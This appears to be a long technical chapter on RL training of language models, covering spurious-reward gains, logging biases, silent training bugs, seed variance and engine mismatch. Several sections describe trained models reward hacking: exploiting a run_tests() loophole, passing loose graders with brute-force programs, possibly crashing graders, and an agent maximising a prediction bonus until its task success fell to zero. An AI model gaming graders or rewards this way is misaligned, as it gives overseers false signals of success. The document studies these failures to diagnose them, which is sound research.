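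Researchers have studied the shift toward favorite answers in many experiments, though mostly by measuring benchmark scores. There is less evidence about software faults and changes in the sample. Engineers have described how these happen, but have published few reward curves that show the resulting jump.

### Giving the same answers more consistently

A policy *sharpens* when it moves probability toward answers it already prefers, which lowers its entropy. Suppose a model solves each of three problems 60% of the time and a fourth 30% of the time, and always gives the same wrong answer to a given problem when it fails. Its mean reward is 0.525. Squaring the probabilities of the two answers to each problem and rescaling them to sum to 1 raises the success rate on the first three problems to $0.36/(0.36+0.16)\approx0.69$ and lowers it on the fourth to $0.09/(0.09+0.49)\approx0.16$. The mean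 reward rises to about 0.56.

If sharpening continues until the model always gives its most likely answer, the mean reward reaches 0.75. The model is more reliable on three problems, but it can't solve any problem it couldn't solve before. If most of those answers were wrong, sharpening would lower the reward.

### Random rewards that raised benchmark scores

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how much a model's improvement depends on the reward. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and gave each response a reward of 1 or 0 at random, with equal probability. After 300 steps, the model's accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding answers that matched incorrect labels raised it by 24.1. Random and incorrect rewards had little effect on most Llama and OLMo models,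 or made them worse.

The training reward in the coin-flip run averages 0.5 whatever the policy does, so it couldn't reflect this improvement. The experiment shows that updates unrelated to correctness can raise accuracy. With a working grader, the same policy change would raise the logged reward, but that is an inference from the benchmark results.

Shao and colleagues trace the effect to clipping. A random advantage has an average of zero and doesn't depend on the response, so without clipping the expected update is zero. Clipping breaks this symmetry, because it removes only positive advantages when a token's ratio $\rho$ is above $1+\varepsilon$ and only negative ones when it is below $1-\varepsilon$. If $\mu$ is the average of $\max(A,0)$, the token's expected contribution to the gradient is

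$$\begin{cases}+\mu\,\nabla_\theta\rho & \text{if }\rho<1-\varepsilon,\\ 0 & \text{if }1-\varepsilon\le\rho\le1+\varepsilon,\\ -\mu\,\nabla_\theta\rho & \text{if }\rho>1+\varepsilon.\end{cases}$$

On average, these updates push a token back toward its old probability, but they treat likely and unlikely tokens differently. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, a token whose old probability was 0.85 can never get the downward push, which would start only above 1.02, but it still gets an upward push if it falls below 0.68. A token whose old probability was 0.02 gets the downward push as soon as it passes 0.024. Shao and colleagues argue that over many updates this favors whatever the model already tends to write.

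One thing that Qwen2.5-Math-7B tends to write is Python. Before training, 65% of its responses contained code whose output the model predicted without running it. These responses were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training on random rewards eventually raised the share with code to 95.6%. If both accuracies had stayed the same, this shift would have raised overall accuracy to

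$$0.956\times60.9\%+0.044\times28.0\%\approx59.5\%,$$

which is about half of the measured gain. The paper presents code as a case study rather than a full explanation, and mentions less repetition as another helpful change.

A test that involved no training supports the idea that a change of style can raise accuracy. When the researchers made the original model begin each response with "Let's solve this using Python", its accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%.

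With most of the rewards, the share of responses with code reached about 90% within 15 steps, though it rose more slowly with random rewards. It also rose sharply with correct rewards, then declined as the model got better at solving problems in words. Part of an early jump in reward in an ordinary run may therefore come from the model settling on a style it already used.

### How much of the gain is real?

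Critics have questioned the starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the accuracies in several papers with official or standardized results and found discrepancies. Graphcore's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of the work, estimates that a fairer baseline would remove about 15 points from each gain. That would leave about 5 points for random rewards and 15 for correct ones.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, reproduced the gain and found that the baseline was low partly because the official chat template, a fixed wrapper around each question, made the original Qwen models much less accurate. Much of the apparent improvement from training only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to its accuracy without the template.

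Wu and colleagues attribute the success of random rewards mainly to *contamination*, the presence of test questions in a model's earlier training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Neither model completed any problems this way on LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark.

They then trained the Qwen model on freshly generated arithmetic expressions that it couldn't have memorized. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, while random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain. This is good evidence that the effect doesn't occur on every uncontaminated task. But the new problems also differed from MATH-500 in difficulty and style, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of contamination. Contamination is also compatible with the clipping explanation, since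 the model already gives memorized answers high probability.

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for memorization inside the model. They tracked *perplexity*, which is lower when a text is more predictable to a model. As the Qwen model trained on incorrect rewards, the MATH-500 answers became more predictable to it, while the full text of questions and answers became less predictable. Both became less predictable to Llama and OLMo. The team also identified neurons in the Qwen model that they could adjust to strengthen or weaken its use of memorized answers. On LiveMathBench, accuracy rose only slightly, and the same questions improved under correct, incorrect and random rewards. Yan and colleagues suggest that better formatting may explain that small gain.

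Researchers also disagree about the role of clipping. In *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved when trained on random rewards without clipping, and clipping could make the model worse. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. The team calculated that the unclipped part of the objective was at least 17 times as large as the clipping correction, and concluded that clipping couldn't provide a useful learning signal.

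That calculation compares average sizes and ignores signs. With random rewards, the unclipped part averages to zero, so a much smaller correction with a consistent direction could still matter over hundreds of updates. The runs that improved without clipping are a stronger objection. Shao and colleagues had found no robust gain without clipping, but two of their three ways of avoiding it also cut the number of updates by a factor of eight. The third, removing clipping from the loss, gave erratic results, and some runs reached high accuracy.

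Chen and colleagues also found that entropy fell with clipping and rose without it. Accuracy could still improve without clipping, so sharpening can't be the whole explanation. One run without clipping used a Llama model trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model. Its MATH-500 accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then dropped sharply around step 150 when the gradients exploded. The rewards were random, so neither an exploit nor a useful reward signal could have caused the rise.

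Chen and colleagues conclude that contamination doesn't explain the gains, partly because a smaller, possibly contaminated Qwen model failed to match them. But they note that the Llama model's base and teacher models both show signs of contamination on MATH-500. Their result suggests that contamination isn't sufficient for the gains, but doesn't show whether it is necessary.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that when rewards were random, GRPO and PPO could raise or lower a language model's performance considerably, while RLOO and REBEL left it about the same. In a simple choice problem with no language model, GRPO favored options that were likely at the start, and plain REINFORCE did not.

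The behavior that training amplifies also depends on the task. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle, although the model almost never wrote code. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the dispute and considers it unresolved because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

In February 2026, Shao and colleagues revised their abstract to say that gains from spurious rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends runs with spurious rewards as a control. There is good evidence that accuracy can rise without an informative reward for some models and benchmarks. There is less evidence about how often this causes a visible jump in the reward of an ordinary run.

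### When the average covers different rollouts

The logged reward is an average over the rollouts that reach the trainer. If the selection changes, the average can change even when the policy doesn't.

In an asynchronous system, short rollouts finish first and make up most of the early batches. Suppose 60% of a model's rollouts are short and succeed 30% of the time, while the other 40% are long and succeed 80% of the time. The model's true mean reward is $0.6\times0.3+0.4\times0.8=0.50$. If short rollouts make up 90% of the first batches, the logged reward starts at $0.9\times0.3+0.1\times0.8=0.35$. It then rises to 0.50 as the long rollouts arrive, even if the learning rate is zero.

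If short rollouts succeed more often than long ones, the logged reward starts too high and falls. Scoring time can have the same effect. *RollPacker* (2025) found that correct programs often finish their tests much faster than failing ones, so a trainer that takes the first scored responses would log too many successes at the start.

Developers of large models have built safeguards against this bias. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a system that can discard short rollouts that return early, so that the model doesn't overfit to them. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one that generates several batches' worth of rollouts before the first update. It then sorts the waiting rollouts by length, divides them into bins and draws one from each bin for every batch. Neither paper measures how far the bias had moved the reward.

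The bias isn't inevitable. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) notes that asynchronous training can favor tasks that finish or fail quickly, but in two of its runs the number of steps spent on each task stayed within two steps of the median. The tasks therefore stayed balanced, though short and long rollouts within each task may not have.

Filtering can cause a larger jump. Many systems drop groups with identical scores because they provide no training signal in GRPO. Suppose that, out of 100 prompts, a model never solves 50, always solves 10, and solves the other 40 half the time. The mean reward over all prompts is $0.10+0.40\times0.5=0.30$. The filter removes the 60 prompts that the model always or never solves and almost none of the others, so the mean over the remaining groups is about 0.50. If the filter is turned on mid-run and the reward is logged after filtering, the curve jumps from 0.30 to 0.50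 with no change in the policy. If the model always solved 50 prompts and never solved 10, the same filter would lower the logged reward from 0.70 to 0.50.

For a prompt that the model solves with probability $p$, the expected score of a group of $G$ rollouts that survives the filter is

$$\frac{p-p^G}{1-p^G-(1-p)^G}.$$

With eight rollouts per group, filtering makes a success rate of 0.1 show up in the logs as about 0.18 and one of 0.9 as about 0.82. With two rollouts, every group that survives filtering has one success and one failure, so the logged reward is always 0.50. Filtering can therefore make the logged reward jump when it begins and hide real progress afterwards.

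The share of groups that pass the filter can also change a lot during training. *ARC* (2026) recorded a fall from 0.53 to 0.27 over 88 steps of a production run, so by the end the filtered batches contained only about a quarter of the groups the model generated.

The order of the data can also make the reward jump. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that sorting prompts by predicted response length puts short responses in the early batches and long ones later. If the problems with longer responses are harder, the reward falls over each pass through the data and jumps back up when the next pass begins. The proposed system groups prompts of similar length but shuffles the groups into a balanced order. It is meant to keep the GPUs busy, but it should also reduce these swings in reward.

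### When the scoring or the software changes

Verma's catalog of failures includes many bugs that produce no error message. Some are in veRL and TRL, two open-source training libraries, and Verma links to reports of them on the projects' issue trackers. The catalog gives each bug's symptoms, but where it doesn't mention the reward, the effects in this table follow from how the bug works.

| Fault | Effect on the logged reward | What could cause a later jump upward |
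|---|---|---|
| The grader fails to recognize correct answers | Lowers it | A repaired grader, or a policy that learns the accepted notation |
| The trainer counts a missing score as 0 | Lowers it if failures earn 0; can raise it if failures earn less | A repaired grader, or more missing scores when failures earn less than 0 |
| The loss includes padding | No direct effect; later updates could move it either way | No predictable cause |
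| The sampler doesn't receive new weights | Freezes it, apart from noise | A successful copy, if the trained weights are better |
| The sampler produces gibberish after a weight copy | Lowers it | A correct copy |
| The sampler ignores the temperature setting and uses 0 | Raises it if most of the model's favorite answers are right | The moment when the fault begins |
| The system loads the wrong checkpoint | Raises or lowers it | A restart that loads a better model |

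A grader that rejects correct answers can cause a jump in two ways. Suppose a policy solves 60% of problems but writes half of its correct answers as fractions. If the grader accepts only decimals, the reward is 0.30. If an engineer repairs the grader during the run, the reward immediately doubles. Otherwise, GRPO reinforces decimals whenever a group contains both forms, and the reward can climb to 0.60 as the policy changes its notation. The policy hasn't learned any mathematics, but it isn't using an exploit, because its answers are correct.

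The effect of a missing score depends on the reward scale. Verma warns that the trainer can silently record 0 when the reward function returns nothing. If scores are 0 and 1, a missing score counts as a failure. But if wrong answers earn −1, a grader that crashes on some of them raises the average reward. This becomes an exploit if the policy learns to make the grader crash.

The padding bug affects episodes in which the model never writes an end marker. The trainer then treats the filler that pads the response to the maximum length as part of the response, which distorts the loss, the KL estimate and the advantage normalization. Existing rollouts keep their scores, so the reward changes only as the faulty updates change the policy. Verma considers this bug especially dangerous because it can bias a whole run without stopping it.

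The temperature fault is the one most likely to raise the reward without changing the weights. Verma reports that vLLM can silently switch to temperature 0 when a program requests only one sample per prompt. In the earlier example with four problems, this switch would make the model always give its most likely answer, and the mean reward would rise from 0.525 to 0.75. The switch would also stop exploration. If a trainer built each group from separate requests, the responses in a group would be nearly identical, and GRPO would provide almost no learning signal.

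A failed weight copy instead keeps the reward flat. In the TRL bug, the sampler shares GPUs with the trainer and releases its memory during updates. When it resumes, it doesn't receive the new weights, so it keeps sampling from the old policy however much the trainer's policy changes. A later successful copy would give the sampler all the accumulated changes at once. The reward could then jump upward, but it could also collapse, as accuracy did in Li and colleagues' uncorrected run with a sampler that kept its original weights.

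## How much can runs that differ only in random seed disagree?

After an unexplained jump or collapse, an engineer can repeat the run with a different random seed and see whether it happens again. In published repeats, some collapses recurred at nearly the same point with every seed, while one exploit took hold in only six of ten runs.

### What a seed controls

A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. The same seed always produces the same sequence of random numbers. Reinforcement learning software uses these numbers to shuffle the prompts and sample tokens. Some teams leave the original model fixed and train an *adapter*, a small set of added weights. The seed then also sets the adapter's starting values.

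Two runs with the same seed can still diverge. The sampling engine picks each token by comparing a random number with the model's probabilities. Kernels whose results depend on batch size shift those probabilities slightly, and if the random number lies close to the boundary between two tokens, the shift changes the choice. If this happened to one token in a million, a batch of 2,048 responses with 500 tokens each would contain about one changed token. That response then continues differently and may get a different score, which changes the update and every later rollout. In an asynchronous system, the order in which rollouts finish also depends on hardware timing, which the seed doesn't control.

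### Collapses that recur with every seed

Song and colleagues used one seed for most of their sweep of staleness and learning rate, then repeated part of it with two more seeds. They trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama model and sent new weights to the sampler every 32 updates. At each of the four learning rates that caused a collapse, all three runs collapsed in the same batch of rollouts. That batch came from the first, second, fifth or tenth new copy of the weights, depending on the learning rate. Before the collapse, the runs' mean rewards agreed to within 0.02. At one learning rate, the reward fell in two stages in all three runs.

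Each batch covers 32 updates, so the agreement between runs is more meaningful at the lower learning rates. At the lowest of the four rates, every run collapsed between updates 288 and 320, so the collapse times differed by at most about 10%.

The team also ran three seeds at four even lower learning rates, and none of those runs collapsed within 500 updates. At two of the rates, the collapse clock would have predicted a failure before then.

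Song and colleagues attribute the agreement to the steady drift in their proposed feedback loop. As long as the drift keeps its direction, it moves the weights a distance proportional to the number of updates $t$. Random differences between batches partly cancel, so their total grows only in proportion to $\sqrt t$. If the drift per update is 1 and the noise is 3, the noise amounts to

$$\frac{3\sqrt t}{t}=\frac{3}{\sqrt t}$$

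of the distance traveled, which is 30% after 100 updates and 15% after 400. Very close to the stability boundary, noise might decide whether a drift takes hold at all, and different seeds could then give different outcomes.

### Final scores

Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, measured how much the seed affects reinforcement learning on competitive programming problems. Their strictest grader ran every test. Looser graders ran only the tests with short inputs, which slow brute-force programs can pass, so writing such programs is a mild exploit of those graders. They trained models with 32 billion and 7 billion parameters under three of the graders, using three seeds each time.

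After 6,000 steps, the standard deviation in the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy was at most about 0.5 percentage points. For example, accuracy was 61.7% ± 0.5 with a loose grader and 61.6% ± 0.2 with the strictest one. The smaller model's standard deviation was about 0.7 to 1.0 points.

The larger model's failures varied more between seeds than its accuracy did, so runs with nearly the same accuracy can have noticeably different mixes of failures. On hard problems, 17.3% ± 1.3 of its programs ran out of time or memory after training with the loose grader, compared with 8.7% ± 0.9 after training with the strictest. Wrong answers and crashes together made up 37.5% ± 0.7 with the loose grader and 49.0% ± 3.3 with the strictest. The brute-force exploit appeared reliably, since the difference between graders was several times the spread between seeds. Brute force is a familiar way to write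 a program, so probably no run had to discover it by luck.

A much larger spread comes from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained an adapter to make a mixture-of-experts model with about 35 billion parameters reason in Greek. They ran the training three times, changing only the seed, which set the adapter's starting values and the order of the data.

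| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Responses without the requested answer line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or training recipe that the paper measured. The largest such effect was 6.9 points, which Kirouane and Petrocheilos still consider real because they estimated it from 15 separately trained runs. Seed 43's low score may partly reflect missing answer lines rather than worse reasoning. Other behavior hardly changed across the three runs. The model always reasoned in Greek, and its typical reasoning was between 132 and 152 words long.

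These results don't show how much a reinforcement learning run would vary. Supervised fine-tuning has no rollouts, so a chance difference can't change the data the model later learns from. The two studies also used different models and tasks, so their results don't establish that either kind of training is generally more sensitive to the seed.

Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that their standard deviation of 4.4 points is compatible with a true value from 2.3 to 27.7. By the same calculation, a standard deviation of 0.5 from three programming runs is compatible with a true value of up to 3.1 points. If the spread is the same under all three graders, pooling the runs from all three lowers that upper limit to about 1.1 points.

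### Does the onset of an exploit depend on the seed?

Two projects trained models with ten seeds on the `run_tests()` loophole. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, all ten runs on the harder problems learned to hack, but only six of ten did on the easier ones.

Deng and colleagues measured how much the onset varies between seeds by testing eight training recipes on the 4-billion-parameter model, with ten seeds per recipe. All runs of a recipe saw the problems in the same order, so data order doesn't explain their differences. The team repeatedly split each recipe's ten runs into two groups of five and used one group's median onset to predict the other's. The predictions were off by 23.5% on average.

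A single run is less predictable than the median of five. If onsets are normally distributed, an average error of 23.5% implies a standard deviation of roughly 40% of the typical onset. An exploit that usually takes over around step 100 could then easily do so at step 60 or step 140.

The error also depended on the recipe. It was 8.8% when easy problems came first and 44.5% when the problems most prone to hacking came last. It was exactly zero for the recipe with the lowest learning rate, but this probably doesn't mean that the onset was perfectly predictable. The team recorded the final step as the onset for any run that never reached it, so the error would also be zero if most of the runs never reached the onset.

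Chance affects the timing of reward hacking more if the model first has to find the exploit by accident. Suppose that each step has a 1% chance of producing a successful hack, and that one success is enough to make reward start climbing. The average wait is then 100 steps, with a standard deviation of about 100. About 37% of runs would still have no successful hack after 100 steps, and 5% would have none after 300. If the climb instead needs 20 successes, the standard deviation falls to about 22% of the average wait, because lucky and unlucky stretches partly cancel.

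Doubling the length of the runs on easier problems changed little, so waiting time doesn't explain every run without reward hacking. On those problems, honest solutions may have become common early enough that the exploit had too little advantage to spread.

Deng and colleagues also built a simulator that predicts the onset without training the target model. For every problem, it tracks the probabilities of a correct response, a hack and any other response. It samples responses at random and updates the probabilities according to patterns learned from earlier runs. When fitted to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, it predicted the larger model's median onset with an average error of 11.3%, about half the error of an estimate from five real runs. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with about 245 for five runs of the larger model. The simulator needs a known exploit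 and a detector for it, so it can't reveal a loophole that nobody has noticed.

### How often do a few seeds miss an exploit?

If an exploit takes hold in a fraction $p$ of runs and the runs are independent, the probability that it takes hold in none of $n$ runs with different seeds is $(1-p)^n$. For an exploit that takes hold in 20% of runs, the probability that three seeds all turn out free of it is $0.8^3$, or about 51%.

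| Share of runs in which the exploit takes hold | Missed by 1 seed | Missed by 3 | Missed by 5 | Missed by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 20% | 80% | 51% | 33% | 11% |
| 60% | 40% | 6% | 1% | 0.01% |

If an exploit takes hold in 20% of runs, an engineer would need 14 seeds for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Three clean runs rule out very little, since even an exploit that takes hold in 63% of runs would be absent from all three about 5% of the time. These figures hold only if the runs last long enough for the exploit to appear and someone recognizes it when it does.

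### What do matching or differing runs say about the cause?

If a collapse recurs with several seeds, an unlucky batch or a one-time hardware fault is unlikely to be the whole cause. But the runs share a grader, a learning rate, a training set and software, and a problem in any of these can affect every run. Stale samples produced the same collapse in all three Llama runs, and a flawed grader led to hacking in all ten runs on harder problems.

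Different outcomes across seeds are just as hard to interpret. They show that chance affected the result, which can happen either because the model has to find a rare exploit or because the settings are close to a stability boundary. One of the three Greek fine-tuning runs did much worse than the other two, even though there was no reward to hack.

Repeated runs can favor either instability or an exploit, depending on how often each would recur, and an engineer facing a new failure rarely knows either rate. Suppose two more seeds both reproduce a failure. If an instability would recur in 90% of runs and an exploit in 60%, the result is $0.9^2/0.6^2\approx2.3$ times as likely under instability. If the exploit would recur in every run, the result is instead $1/0.9^2\approx1.2$ times as likely under the exploit.

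### Verma's advice on single-seed results

Verma recommends deciding how many seeds to run from the size of the difference that the experiment has to detect. To detect a true difference $\Delta$ between two configurations, each one needs about

$$n\approx\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

seeds, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With the $\sigma$ of about 5 percentage points that Verma reports, a 5-point gain needs 16 seeds per configuration, a 3-point gain needs 44 and a 2-point gain needs 99. A caption in the book describes a 5-point gain as defensible with three seeds, but the formula and the table under that caption both call for 16.

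The number of seeds this standard formula gives depends heavily on $\sigma$. For a 2-point gain, it gives about 76 seeds with the 4.4-point spread in the Greek runs and about four with the 1-point spread in the smaller programming model. Reducing the spread can therefore save runs. Verma found that training with a 4-bit number format cut $\sigma$ to about a third of its value in BF16, which reduced the seeds needed for one comparison from 56 to about 7.

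The value of $\sigma$ has to come from separate training runs. Differences between checkpoints of one run don't measure it, and neither does the uncertainty from a limited number of test questions. Verma had to retract an early claim that the 4-bit format matched BF16 in quality, because it rested on a single seed.

Verma accepts a single seed for some measurements of a fixed system. One example is a method that speeds up text generation by having a lightweight component propose tokens for the main model to accept or reject. The average number of accepted tokens varied little between prompts, and the result changed by only 1.6 percentage points across temperature settings, so Verma put the uncertainty at about 2 points. This reasoning doesn't extend to training gains or to claims that a method is stable, because testing one trained model on thousands of prompts can measure it precisely but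 can't show what another training run would have produced.

Verma also warns against blaming the seed too quickly when a result doesn't reproduce. In one case, the cause was an updated software library. The book recommends recording the versions of the model, sampling engine and GPU software with every run, along with the kernel settings and a fingerprint of the evaluation script.

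## Can the optimizer exploit numerical errors, and can an exploit look like instability?

Some failures have features of both reward hacking and optimization instability. A mismatch between the sampling and training engines changes what the updates maximize, so training might exploit numerical errors much as it exploits a flaw in the grader. Conversely, a badly designed reward can drive the success rate to zero, which looks like an optimization failure.

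### How a mismatch changes the objective

In some runs the mismatch keeps growing, even though the system copies the weights to the sampler at every step. In *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that the mismatch grows because it adds a spurious term to the training objective, and training then optimizes that term. They call this *objective-level hacking*. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as a reward for an answer that a program can check.)

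To derive the term, ignore clipping and let $X_t=\rho_tA/(G|o|)$ be one token's contribution to the GRPO objective. If the training engine had written the rollouts, the trainer would maximize $J=\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[\sum_tX_t]$. But the sampling engine writes them, which changes how often each token appears. Reweighting each token by $q_t/p_t=1/k_t$ expresses the actual objective as an average over the training engine's tokens:

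$$J'\approx\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\Big[\sum_t\frac{X_t}{k_t}\Big],\qquad J'-J\approx\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\Big[\sum_tX_t\Big(\frac1{k_t}-1\Big)\Big].$$

At any point in a response, the average of $q/p$ over the training engine's tokens is $\sum p\cdot(q/p)=\sum q=1$. The factor $1/k_t-1$ therefore averages to zero, and the average of its product with $X_t$ is a covariance:

$$J'-J\approx\sum_t\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{train}}\Big(X_t,\frac1{k_t}\Big).$$

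The result is approximate because the advantages in a group depend on one another and the formula reweights each token but not the text before it.

For example, suppose the training engine gives two possible tokens a probability of 0.5 each, while the sampling engine gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The first token has an advantage of +1 and the second −1. Leaving out the constant $1/(G|o|)$, the objective should be $0.5-0.5=0$, but the mismatch raises it to $0.6-0.4=0.2$ on the sampler's rollouts.

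Dong and colleagues suggest that the model will learn to favor tokens to which the sampler assigns too much probability when the advantage is positive, and to avoid them when it is negative. This could move the weights toward values where the sampling and training engines' probabilities differ more.

That last step doesn't follow from the formula. The ratio $k_t$ uses the old weights, so it stays fixed while the trainer updates on a batch, and the gradient gives each token the wrong weight without rewarding a larger mismatch. The extra term therefore acts much like the drift described by Marek and Ryabinin, which narrows the gap between the engines when the advantage is positive and widens it when the advantage is negative. If every token at a given point has the same advantage, the extra term's gradient equals the drift at the start of a batch.

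### Experiments that changed the token weights

Dong and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, on math problems. They measured the mismatch by the standard deviation of $k$ over all tokens in a step. Truncated importance sampling, which changes the token weights but not the engines, markedly slowed the growth of the mismatch but didn't stop it, so the team suspects other causes too.

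Clipping also changes token weights, because a clipped token contributes no gradient. The team kept the lower clipping limit at 0.8 and set the upper limit to 1.2, 1.24 or 1.28. The mismatch grew faster with a tighter upper limit, although clipping initially affected only 0.15% to 0.24% of tokens. The mismatch did not grow abnormally with a method that clips whole responses.

To test causation, the team started from this stable method and distorted the weights. In most of these runs, they applied a constant multiplier to the contribution of every token with a probability below 0.1.

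| Injected change | Abnormal growth in mismatch |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| Unlikely tokens count 1.2 times as much | Yes |
| Unlikely tokens count 2 times as much | Yes, faster |
| Unlikely tokens count 3 times as much | Yes, fastest |
| Unlikely tokens count for nothing | Yes |
| Random weights with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2 | No |

This is good evidence that biased token weights can make the mismatch grow in this model. The team concludes that bias, rather than noise, is the main cause, but its test of noise was weak. Random weights with a standard deviation of 0.2 raise the average squared weight only from 1 to 1.04, so they add little to the noise already in the gradient. The result doesn't refute Zhang and colleagues, who attribute the growing mismatch to noisy updates.

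Dong and colleagues also found that going back to an earlier checkpoint or changing the training data didn't prevent the collapse. They propose that the sampling engine tends to produce tokens whose probability it overestimates, especially unlikely ones, so a larger mismatch distorts the weights of these tokens further, and the distorted weights then enlarge the mismatch.

### Is "hacking" the right word?

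For the analogy with reward hacking to hold, a larger mismatch would have to raise the objective. The injection experiments suggest that the mismatch can grow without doing so. The injected weights depended on a token's probability and not on the mismatch, so the added term didn't directly reward a larger mismatch, but the mismatch still grew. It grew whether unlikely tokens were given double weight or zero weight, although these changes push the updates in opposite directions. The growth therefore looks more like a side effect of distorted updates than like reward hacking.

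The team cites as evidence of hacking that an estimate of the added term rose during the run in which unlikely tokens counted double. But any optimizer that follows a gradient containing an extra term will tend to increase that term. The rise shows that the distortion influenced training, but not whether a larger mismatch was beneficial to the optimizer.

*TRIAGE* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains how the mismatch can grow without any incentive to widen it. Let $\delta=\log p-\log q$ be the gap for one token, where $p$ is the training engine's probability and $q$ is the sampler's. An update changes $\log p$ roughly in proportion to the advantage $A$, so if the sampler stays fixed, $\tfrac12\delta^2$ changes roughly in proportion to $A\delta$. The gap therefore widens when $A$ and $\delta$ have the same sign. For example, if a response fails and the training engine already gives one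 of its tokens a lower probability than the sampler does, the update lowers that probability further.

The team tested this on models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, using 4-bit numbers in both engines. They compared two groups of tokens whose gaps the updates should widen: those whose advantage and gap are both negative, and those whose advantage and gap are both positive. The ratio of the negative group to the positive group, weighted by the size of the advantage, rose from 1.02 to 2.32 in the smaller model and from 1.34 to 1.85 in the larger one. This happened before the mismatch exploded, when at least 83% of the smaller model's tokens and 92% of the larger model's still had gaps below 0.05. The analysis covers only a single update with a fixed sampler, so it doesn't explain why the gap persists after the next weight copy.

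Another experiment by Marek and Ryabinin points to ordinary gradient bias. They slightly perturbed the sampler's weights and trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with different reward scales. Training was least stable when correct answers earned 1, wrong answers earned 0 and the trainer subtracted no baseline. It was most stable with a group baseline. Both versions rank the answers identically, but the version without a baseline has a larger average advantage and therefore drifts more.

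One could test this by applying an update computed from the covariance term alone, copying the new weights to both engines, and measuring the mismatch on a fixed set of texts. Repeating the test with the update reversed would provide a control. If the original update consistently increased the mismatch and the reversed one reduced it, that would show that the term pushes the weights toward a larger mismatch. If both increased it, the growth would be a side effect.

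Another test would be to inject the distorted weights into a run with bitwise-identical engines, where the mismatch is always zero. If the policy still deteriorated, the collapse wouldn't require a growing mismatch.

Without these results, "biased gradient" describes the evidence better than "hacking". The term also fits the token updates in the VeXact experiments that moved in the opposite direction from the one their advantage called for. A stricter grader would not correct the updates in any of these cases.

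### A small bonus that drove success to zero

The reverse case comes from Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*. The title refers to a puzzle about agents that minimize surprise: why don't they retreat to a dark room where nothing unexpected happens? Wang trained language models to do household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator. An episode lasted up to 50 steps, and only a completed task earned the main reward of 10. At each step, the agent also predicted features of its next observation, such as its location. A program scored the prediction $\Phi_t$ between 0 and 1, and the agent received a bonus of

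$$r_t=\lambda(\Phi_t-\Phi_{t-1}),\qquad\lambda=0.1.$$

Over an episode, these bonuses add up to $\lambda(\Phi_T-\Phi_0)$, which is at most 0.1. The bonus looks harmless next to a reward of 10, but GRPO's normalization can greatly enlarge it. When every attempt in a group fails, the task reward is the same for all of them and disappears when the trainer subtracts the mean. If the remaining differences are $\lambda s_i$, the advantage is

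$$A_i=\frac{\lambda(s_i-\bar s)}{\lambda\sigma_s}=\frac{s_i-\bar s}{\sigma_s}.$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ cancels in the division, so making the bonus smaller doesn't weaken its effect as long as the bonus still outweighs other small differences, such as penalties for invalid actions. Wang's software pooled all the steps of a group's four attempts, and advantages in these groups reached 5 to 9 in size, compared with about 0.1 without the division. Runs with $\lambda$ at 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 all collapsed.

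The 4-billion-parameter model's success rate reached 34.4% at step 25, began to decline around step 45 and fell to zero by step 85. Its predictions were then perfectly accurate, and every episode ran to the 50-step limit. Wang calls this an *absorbing state* because training couldn't get the policy out of it. Continuing training for 120 steps, phasing out the bonus and removing the division after the collapse all failed to do so.

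The agent had learned to stay where its observations were predictable, which exploits the bonus. A 34% success rate yields about 3.4 reward per episode, while the bonus adds at most 0.1, so the policy lost far more reward than the exploit could gain. A curve combining the success reward and the bonus would show a collapse, and only the separate prediction score would show what the agent had learned to do.

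Wang removed the possible causes one at a time. The table shows the 4-billion-parameter model's success on 140 test games, with one training run per row.

| Prediction bonus | Division by standard deviation | Groups in which every attempt failed | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Kept | 0.7% |
| No | Yes | Kept | 42.9% |
| Yes | No | Kept | 52.9% |
| Yes | Yes | Dropped | 40.7% |
| No | No | Kept | 57.9% |

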